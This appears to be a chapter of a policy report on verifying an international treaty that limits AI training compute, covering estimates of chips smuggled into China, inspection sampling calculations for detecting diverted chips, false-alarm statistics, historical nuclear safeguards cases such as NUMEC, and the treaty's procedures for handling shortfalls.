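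*Recursive inspection games* models a similar contest, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and can detect a violation only in a period they inspect. The game ends when the inspector catches the other side. The last in a series of thefts may bring the largest reward because it completes the material for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions about the rewards, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so a real inspector, who would not know that number, could still follow it.

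A chip thief depends less on the last theft than a plutonium thief does, since fewer chips can do the same work over a longer time. But getting caught late does more harm to the chip thief, because each chip has its own record. If inspectors find one diverted chip, they can trace its serial number to a false failure report, then to the engineer who signed it, and then to every other chip that engineer reported as dead.

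## How much computing power could leak

Researchers have tried to measure only one large leak of AI chips, the smuggling into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. Linked without loss, that many chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 25 minutes. A state under a treaty would face inspectors, which the smugglers did not, but it would also have far more control over its own chips than any smuggler has. The amount it could divert must therefore be calculated separately, and depends mostly on rules that negotiators can choose.

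### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI estimates the number of diverted chips from both the export side and the receiving side. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The servers in the Super Micro indictment and the chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed make up 89% of that total. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for undiscovered schemes.

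The adjustment for undetected smuggling is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, with a median of 25%. It chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds roughly a fifth for buyers who bypass dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but each estimate's range spans a factor of nine or ten. Epoch AI averages the two, which makes the combined range narrower than either and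 perhaps narrower than the evidence justifies.

The think tank CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, each made an earlier estimate using similar methods. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
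| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

These three estimates are not independent. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's, so an error in the CNAS estimate could affect all three.

In an interview about the CSET study of location checks, Tavenner cites an estimate of "over 450,000" advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's median number of chips. Epoch AI's larger figure of 660,000 accounts for the speed of the newer models among them. Feldgoise, one of the study's researchers, compares the known cases to the visible part of an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is hidden. If Epoch AI's list of 282,000 were accurate, the total would be 564,000 with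 50% hidden and 2.8 million with 90% hidden.

Documents alone reveal very little of this. C4ADS found records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. The total of around 500 chips is roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, but 500 chips are already nearly four times the 129 that could complete a forbidden run in 90 days.

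Trade statistics suggest the amount could be larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. That number is an upper limit on what the gap could contain, because the trade figures also include ordinary servers and two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons. But the comparison is easy to make, and the IAEA does the same check when it matches one state's shipments against another's receipts.

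Estimates of chip smuggling have risen over time. CNAS (2023) gave an upper bound for 2025 of about 4% of AI chips produced worldwide, in the best case for smugglers. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Part of its evidence was 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers told the truth. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, or about 3.4% of the capacity added worldwide that year, which is close to CNAS's 2023 upper bound.

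Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* relays analysts' claims that China has received up to 1.5 million smuggled Nvidia GPUs, which together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. Many of those GPUs would be faster than an H100, so the claim implies more computing power than the top of Epoch AI's range, though it may cover a longer period. For now, the claim is better treated as a sign that the upper end is uncertain than as a new central estimate.

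### Why smuggling is a poor guide to diversion

Nobody kept count of the chips that were smuggled. Once a buyer in Southeast Asia had paid for a server, no inspector had the right to check for it by serial number every month, and the Commerce Department could make only occasional visits. A treaty verifier with a complete register would have noticed most of these losses quickly. If 3% of a country's five million chips were missing, that would be 150,000 chips, and inspectors who looked for 100 chips picked at random from the register would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

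In other ways the smugglers had a harder task than a state would. They had to buy chips from companies that were supposed to refuse them, move them across borders and then advertise for customers. Journalists found more than 70 distributors through these advertisements, and half of Epoch AI's method relies on them. A government that moves its own chips from one building to another needs no dealers, so this evidence would not exist. It could also order its police and customs officers to ignore the transfers. No state has yet tried to divert its own declared chips under inspection, and the smuggling figures don't show how often one would succeed.

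They do show that large losses can come from a few schemes. If two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the known total, an average leakage rate is a poor guide to any single year, and a verifier should expect some years with almost no diversion and an occasional year with a great deal. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier transactions.

### The share that Plan A expects to find

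Plan A, the proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime, includes the most explicit forecast of how many chips would escape a treaty. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects investigators to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in data centers that each use as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

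The project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% range, and it assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. A hidden share of 1.5% is therefore just above the pessimistic end of the range, not the central forecast. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, according to the post.

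Converting these percentages into chips requires an estimate of the world stock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error of around one million, which it described as about 5% of the total, implying a stock of about 20 million. Capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025 and growth has continued at that pace, the world had about 60 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026.

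| Share hidden | Of 20 million H100-equivalents | Of 60 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | 840,000 |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 900,000 |

The project's median is larger, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its agreement comes later. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the agreement in 2029, when their scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so the median is 0.75% of the stock. According to one reply in the discussion, this figure does not yet account for the chance that somebody discovers the project afterwards.

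A small share of the world's chips can be a much larger share of one country's. Astral Codex Ten writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit, but the project's range refers to world computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, so China has about 9% of the total. If a covert project obtained 1.4% of the world's computing power entirely from Chinese stock, it would have about 15% of China's. That share would be lower if some of the chips came from abroad, but American auditors could still be missing far more than 1.5% of China's chips.

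Most of this loss would also happen before the treaty's accounting begins. A state with a year to prepare can buy chips through front companies and leave them out of its first declaration. Plan A's range is therefore mainly an estimate of how incomplete the opening inventory would be, and is of little use for estimating diversion from an existing register.

Whether a 1.5% leak is tolerable depends on the treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 300,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in under an hour. Plan A instead lets licensed projects keep growing, so a covert project falls behind them for lack of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project calculation that the hidden share would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* objects that if a human brain performs about a quadrillion operations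 a second, roughly what one H100 can do, 1.5 million H100-equivalents might run a great many artificial minds, and asks what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the algorithms that others had agreed not to use. The reply in the thread is that a covert project can copy published algorithms but not chips, which is why the plan restricts algorithmic progress and allows more hardware. This is a reasonable answer about ideas that leak in from outside, but it doesn't address how much a secret team could discover for itself.

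### A worked estimate for five million chips

Suppose a state has declared five million H100s and has no undeclared chips. That number is realistic for a large country. CSIS's *Securing the AI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, though many of China's are weaker than an H100. The other inputs are assumptions, and the results illustrate how the rules interact rather than forecast what any state would do.

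If the state reports 5% of its chips as failed each year, it makes 250,000 reports. If a tenth of them are false, and the verifier accepts reports without seeing the chips, then

*5,000,000 × 5% × 10% = 25,000 chips leak each year*

That is 194 times the significant quantity for a 90-day interval. The verifier could hardly infer the diversion from failure statistics, because the state's true failure rate would be 4.5% instead of 5%, and honest operators' rates differ by more than that. After five years the state would have taken 125,000 chips, equivalent to perhaps 60,000 current ones if a chip's relative value halves every two years.

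The leak almost disappears if the state has to hand over each dead chip. Inspectors who asked for a random 29 of the supposedly failed chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state could not produce. To keep diverting chips, the state would have to leave dummies in the racks instead.

Now suppose that inspectors test 3,000 chips drawn at random from the whole register, with a test that no dummy can pass. Each dummy has a 0.06% chance of being in the sample. If the state will accept a 20% risk of detection, it can install *d* dummies, where

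*(1 − 3,000 ÷ 5,000,000)^d = 0.80, so d ≈ 370*

If inspectors draw a new sample every month, the same dummies must go undetected twelve times in a year. At the same total risk, the state can then keep only about 31 in place for the year. Two rules, one requiring dead chips and one requiring random tests, reduce the number from 25,000 chips to 31. The tests would need only 36 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks a year each.

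However, even 31 chips could do almost all the work of a run of 10²⁴ operations in a year, and 370 chips could do about as much in a month. Either way, a state that attempted one forbidden run would have about a four in five chance of finishing it undetected. To have a 95% chance of catching such a run, about 470 inspectors would have to test about 39,000 chips a month.

The risk of 20% is also a guess, because nobody knows what odds would be acceptable to a smuggler who could go to prison or a government that could lose the treaty. A state that believed its rival was already cheating might take a much greater risk, while one that valued the agreement might not accept even 5%.

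### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The base case has five million chips, 3,000 perfect tests a month, compulsory return of dead chips and a state that accepts a 20% risk over the year. The last column shows how many runs of 10²⁴ operations the leaked chips could complete if they worked for a full year.

| Change to the base case | Chips outside monitoring | Forbidden runs in a year |
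|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 1 |
| State accepts a 5% risk | 7 | 0.2 |
| State accepts a 50% risk | 96 | 3 |
| 30,000 tests a month | 3 | 0.1 |
| One round of tests a year | 370 | 12 |
| Test catches half of the dummies | 62 | 2 |
| Test catches one dummy in ten | 310 | 10 |
| 1% of failed chips leave no remains, and a tenth of those claims are false | 280 | 9 |
| State need not produce dead chips | 25,000 | 790 |
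| Operators may refuse 1% of requests | 34,000 | 1,100 |
| Inspectors may not enter sites with 1% of the chips | Up to 50,000 | 1,600 |

The rules on access and disposal matter most. Dropping any one of them multiplies the leak by about a thousand, while using a test that misses nine dummies in ten multiplies it by ten. This comparison holds only if the test has some chance of catching each dummy, because sampling can't limit the number of dummies that always pass.

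Refusals weaken inspections so much because the operator can choose when to refuse. A data center may have good reasons to turn inspectors away from a rack, such as a long training job, and a treaty might sensibly allow 30 refusals in every 3,000 requests. But the state knows which chips are dummies and can save its refusals for those. With 34,000 dummies in place, an average sample would contain about 20, so the state could still refuse access to all of them in a month when the sample contained somewhat more. Counting each refused chip as missing until inspectors have seen it would remove the benefit of refusing, and an honest operator would lose only the time needed for a later visit.

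Exempt sites are harder to deal with, because governments will want to keep inspectors out of some military and intelligence facilities. If these hold 1% of the stock, or 50,000 chips, the state can remove them all without affecting any inspection sample. It may not need to move them, since it could run the forbidden training on site. The 50,000 is an upper limit, because the state presumably wants some of those chips for the work it declared. A treaty could limit the diversion by capping the number of chips at exempt sites, or by letting inspectors watch the entrances without going in. Chips left out of an incomplete opening inventory would also escape sampling.

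A larger stock of chips also lets a state keep more dummies at the same risk of detection. If its stock grew 3.3-fold in a year, in line with recent world growth, and inspectors still tested 3,000 chips a month, the number of dummies would rise from 31 to about 100. A treaty that halted production would avoid this problem.

A higher training limit would make the accounts look much stronger. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 3,170 chips working for a year, ten times as many as would leak even with a test that catches one dummy in ten. If the limit were 10²⁶, only the last three rows of the table would allow a violation. With the limit at 10²⁴, the accounts have to detect the loss of four servers among 625,000, so even small weaknesses in the tests matter.

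### What a covert facility would still need

Diverted chips must be installed before they can be used, and this gets harder as their number grows. The Decoder reported that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. That is about 0.67 kilowatts each, so 31 chips would need around 21 kilowatts. They would fit in four servers in one room with a modest cooling system, and one or two of the chips would probably fail during the year. The state would also need storage, training data, a few engineers who could keep quiet and fast links between the servers, none of which would be hard for a government to find.

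At the same rate, 25,000 chips need about 17 megawatts and 300,000 need about 200 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes systems of more than 100,000 chips as costing billions of dollars and using as much power as a medium-sized city. A state could make 25,000 chips harder to find by spreading them over more than 250 sites of fewer than 100 each, but it would need staff, power and secrecy at every site and could not easily combine the chips for a single large run. Satellites, electricity records and informers are therefore more likely to expose the largest leaks in the table than a leak of 31 chips, which would leave almost no trace.

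## When a shortfall counts as evidence of cheating

When inspectors cannot find a declared chip, they know which chip is missing but not whether the cause is an error, careless disposal or diversion. Someone has to decide which it was, usually before all the facts are known. Either a false accusation or an ignored violation could wreck a treaty.

### From a missing chip to an accusation

Inspectors would first recount the chips, search the neighbouring racks, and check the books of every site that had sent or received chips since the last visit. These checks should reveal most clerical errors.

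If the chip is still missing, the next step is to ask the state about it. Under Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any member can raise a concern with another, and the member raising it also informs the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, whose first members would be the United States and China. The other state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is modelled, allows ten days for an explanation.

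If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If an inspection is approved, the state has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors already have access to declared data centers, so they would need a challenge inspection mainly to look for the chip elsewhere. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

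Despite the short deadlines, a state that diverted enough chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations before the process ended. If the recount took two days, the explanation five, the Council's decision seven and access one, the process would last 15 days. About 770 H100s could complete the run in that time, but 129 would complete only a sixth of it.

### What the IAEA can conclude

Nuclear inspectors rarely expect to prove that a state has diverted material, because they are unlikely to find a finished weapon. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement therefore lets its Board of Governors report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". According to an American review of the negotiations, cited in Carlson's *IAEA safeguards* (2022), the clause lets the Board act without a definitive finding of non-compliance.

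Under the clause, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections did provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer more. It can't infer diversion merely because nobody knows what happened to the material. Carlson thinks the Board needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, which is the usual standard in international fact-finding.

By 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Before reporting a state, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argues that the agency should use special inspections whenever it reaches an impasse. It did not need them in South Korea or Libya, which gave inspectors all the access they asked for. North Korea refused one in 1993,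 and the agency's Board found it in non-compliance that year.

A chip verifier could easily reach the weaker conclusion, because it could list the serial numbers of the chips it had failed to find. But the draft treaty has no equivalent clause for missing chips. Its closest provision, in Article VII, requires a state to switch off hardware if the verifier cannot be confident that nobody is misusing it. That works for chips inspectors can see, but to cover missing chips the treaty would need a rule that failing to produce more than a certain number is a serious breach, whatever the reason.

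### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sites are cheating. A check raises an alarm at 95% of cheating sites and 5% of honest ones, in line with the probabilities recommended for nuclear safeguards. The table shows how many sites would fail one, two and three independent checks.

| Checks failed | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Share of alarms that are real |
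|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Two | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Three | 86 | 1 | 99% |

After one check, only about one alarm in six is real. Each further alarm multiplies the odds of cheating by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. By Carlson's standard, a single alarm would not justify a finding of diversion, but two would. If inspectors require two alarms, ten of the 100 cheats escape, compared with five if they require one.

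This improvement depends on the checks being independent. If half of the false alarms come from errors in the register, a recount against the same register will repeat them. About 260 honest sites would then fail both checks, and only 26% of the double alarms would be real. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the repair depot's own records or the site's electricity use.

Chip accounting has an advantage because the 5% false-alarm rate reflects the difficulty of measuring plutonium, whereas chips can be counted. If a recount and a search of the paperwork cleared all but 0.1% of honest sites, 91% of the remaining alarms would come from cheating sites, assuming these checks cleared no cheating sites.

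However, the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the share of sites that are cheating, which nobody knows. With the original test, a government should put that chance at 2% if it thinks one site in 1,000 is cheating, and at 68% if it thinks one in ten is. Two rivals could therefore agree on every fact about a shortfall and still reasonably disagree about how likely it is to indicate cheating.

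The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of sites. If an honest state has 100 data centers and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, every round of inspections will almost certainly produce at least one. To keep the risk for the whole country at 5%, the verifier would have to cut the rate at each site to about 0.05%.

### The missing uranium at NUMEC

The best-known unresolved shortfall arose at a privately owned plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) opened the plant in the late 1950s and processed highly enriched uranium there, partly for US Navy reactors. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, took a detailed inventory and found more than 90 kilograms of the uranium missing, even after allowing for known losses. That is over three times the 25 kilograms the IAEA now treats as a significant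 quantity.

One explanation is that the plant lost the uranium gradually during normal operation. Uranium can collect in equipment and waste, as plutonium did at Tokai, and it can also soak into floors or escape through ventilation. The commission favoured this explanation and found no evidence of theft, though it could not rule theft out. Workers who later dismantled the plant found uranium in the building and its equipment.

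The other explanation, which some CIA officials came to believe, is that somebody diverted the uranium to Israel's nuclear weapons program. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had business and personal ties to Israel, and Israeli visitors to the plant in 1968 included an intelligence officer, Rafi Eitan. Shapiro always denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged anyone.

The records could not settle the question because losses had not been recorded as they happened. The shortfall had built up over about eight years, and by 1965 nobody could say when any particular kilogram had disappeared. Uranium found in the floor years later did not help much, since some of it might have been left there after the inventory. In the 1960s the government relied largely on making companies pay for uranium they lost, which gave them a financial reason to be careful but did not reveal where the uranium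 went.

Congress's audit office reviewed the case in 1978 and concluded that a prompt joint effort by the agencies involved might have resolved it. The evidence for diversion was mostly circumstantial and came from outside the accounts, as did much of the evidence against it. With serial numbers, investigators at Apollo would at least have known which items were missing and when someone had last seen them. But a chip verifier that let losses accumulate for eight years, or accepted scrap it had not examined, could have similar trouble determining whether chips had been diverted.

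### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

A treaty can work without proof in every case if the risk of exposure keeps states honest. Shavit assumes that the state under inspection is a "covert adversary", which may gain by breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to be following them. Cankaya takes up the same idea, citing the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a state is deterred when:

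*chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain*

If the harm from exposure would be ten times what the state hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. The worked estimate for five million chips assumed that a state would accept a 20% risk of detection, which implies that the harm from exposure would be five times the gain.

Cankaya points out that the need for secrecy favours the verifier. Unlike an attacker who doesn't mind being seen, a covert one can't try again after a failure, so random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating.

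Detection deters cheating only if someone acts on it. If a verifier catches 95% of diversions but only one in ten detections leads to a response, a diversion has a 9.5% chance of drawing a response. A verifier that catches 20% and always gets a response deters about twice as well. The response also has to come before the state finishes training a forbidden model and copies it. After that, the state may no longer care about secrecy, and the draft treaty lets any member withdraw.

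The argument is weakest when the expected gain is enormous. A government might accept almost any penalty if it believed one secret training run would give it a lasting lead over its rivals, but it would have much less reason to take the risk if it thought the lead would last six months.

### Hiding among false alarms

Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch in the records may result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. If a state can plausibly blame a malfunction, the deterrent weakens, but the treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on a procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to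 either error or malice, and asks readers, among other questions, what that procedure should be.

In the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, one reader argued that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal range of errors instead of evading the checks, and rely on repeated false alarms to make the verifier dismiss anomalies. The reader called this a technical problem as well as a political one, because the detector's false alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish. For example, if cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 10%, an alarm raises a 1% suspicion of cheating to only about 2%.

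The objection is strong against its original target, AI programs that would judge what a chip had been used for. Cankaya's draft itself lists a low false alarm rate among the things such programs still need. Better engineering can remove some of the innocent discrepancies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that small differences between repeated AI calculations, which might look like tampering, come from rounding that software can reproduce exactly. Many other innocent explanations for a discrepancy would remain.

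The objection is much weaker for missing chips, because inspectors can keep looking for them. Misplaced chips eventually turn up, but diverted ones stay missing unless the state brings them back. Suppose a state deliberately misfiles hundreds of chips to hide 129 diverted ones in a list of 1,000 absences. If inspectors pick 22 of the 1,000 at random and pursue each until they see the chip or its remains, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip. The state's plan works only if inspectors close cases without finding the chip, so they should never do that just because earlier alarms proved false. They would still need a way to handle genuine thefts and fires that leave nothing to find.

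### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Scientists can estimate how likely a violation is to go undetected, but governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

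According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. If 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and one was a test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the choice between three and seven would still have been political.

The draft treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country could be bargained over in the same way. An honest state with 100 data centers, each inspected quarterly with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about 20 false alarms a year. If just half of them led to a challenge inspection at another site, they would use up half the quota.

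Daley describes a loop that could make agreement harder over time. States fear that inspectors will spy, so they restrict access. The restrictions leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. For chips, it is easy to calculate how many checks a standard requires, but no calculation can show that the standard is adequate. Detecting the loss of 129 chips among a million with 95% probability takes about 23,000 checks. A senator who insisted on 99% would raise that to 35,000, and 99.9% would take 52,000.

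Opponents can also exploit real technical doubts. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but whether a country could use it secretly depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and critics could choose the most alarming ones. To make this harder, Daley recommends that rivals test verification methods together before their positions harden, using agreed threats and experts whom both sides trust. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Daley also wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This seems especially sensible for chips, since the two governments will probably disagree about the threshold once one has found that 100 of the other's chips are missing.

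### Vetoes and refused access

Chip accounting can deter a state only if a shortfall brings a response, and the draft treaty makes a collective response difficult. The Executive Council acts by consensus, and Scher and colleagues give each member a veto over the technical body's decisions. China or the United States could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory and prevent the Council from finding that it had broken the treaty. These two countries have the most AI chips, so their cheating would matter most.

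The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The draft treaty's Council could not copy this rule directly because it has only two members, and excluding both would leave nobody to vote. It could instead let an inspection proceed automatically once the evidence met an agreed standard.

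The veto would not keep a shortfall secret, because the technical body must give all its information to both the United States and China, and each would also run its own verification program. Either could respond alone with trade restrictions or, as a last resort, by force, and the Council would review the action only afterwards. The threat of such a response is still a serious deterrent to a small country. But it is hard to imagine one nuclear power striking another over 129 missing chips, and it would more likely respond by no longer complying either.

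Smaller automatic penalties would be more believable. For example, a state might have to switch off ten declared chips for every one it could not produce, until it found the missing chip or gave a satisfactory explanation. Nobody would have to vote or accuse the state of cheating. Switching off 1,290 chips for a few weeks would barely hurt a state that owned a million, but the penalty could increase the longer the chips stayed missing.

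A state can also stop an investigation by keeping inspectors out. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is a sign of guilt. Refusal is often weak evidence, though, because honest governments also have military and commercial secrets to protect. If 80% of cheating sites and 10% of honest ones refused a visit, and 1% of all sites were cheating, only 7% of the refusals would come from cheating sites. A treaty should therefore make refusal a breach with its own penalty, so that nobody has to guess the motive. Carlson notes that refusing to cooperate can already count as non-compliance with nuclear safeguards.

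A long loss of access leaves inspectors with no reliable closing inventory to compare with the books. This happened in Iran after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and inspections there largely stopped. The IAEA (2025) insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and asked for a special report on its enriched uranium. Inspectors will not have a reliable inventory until they can verify such a report. Military strikes on data centers would cause the same problem for a chip treaty, because inspectors would have to work out which of the missing chips the strikes had destroyed and which had left the building before the attack.
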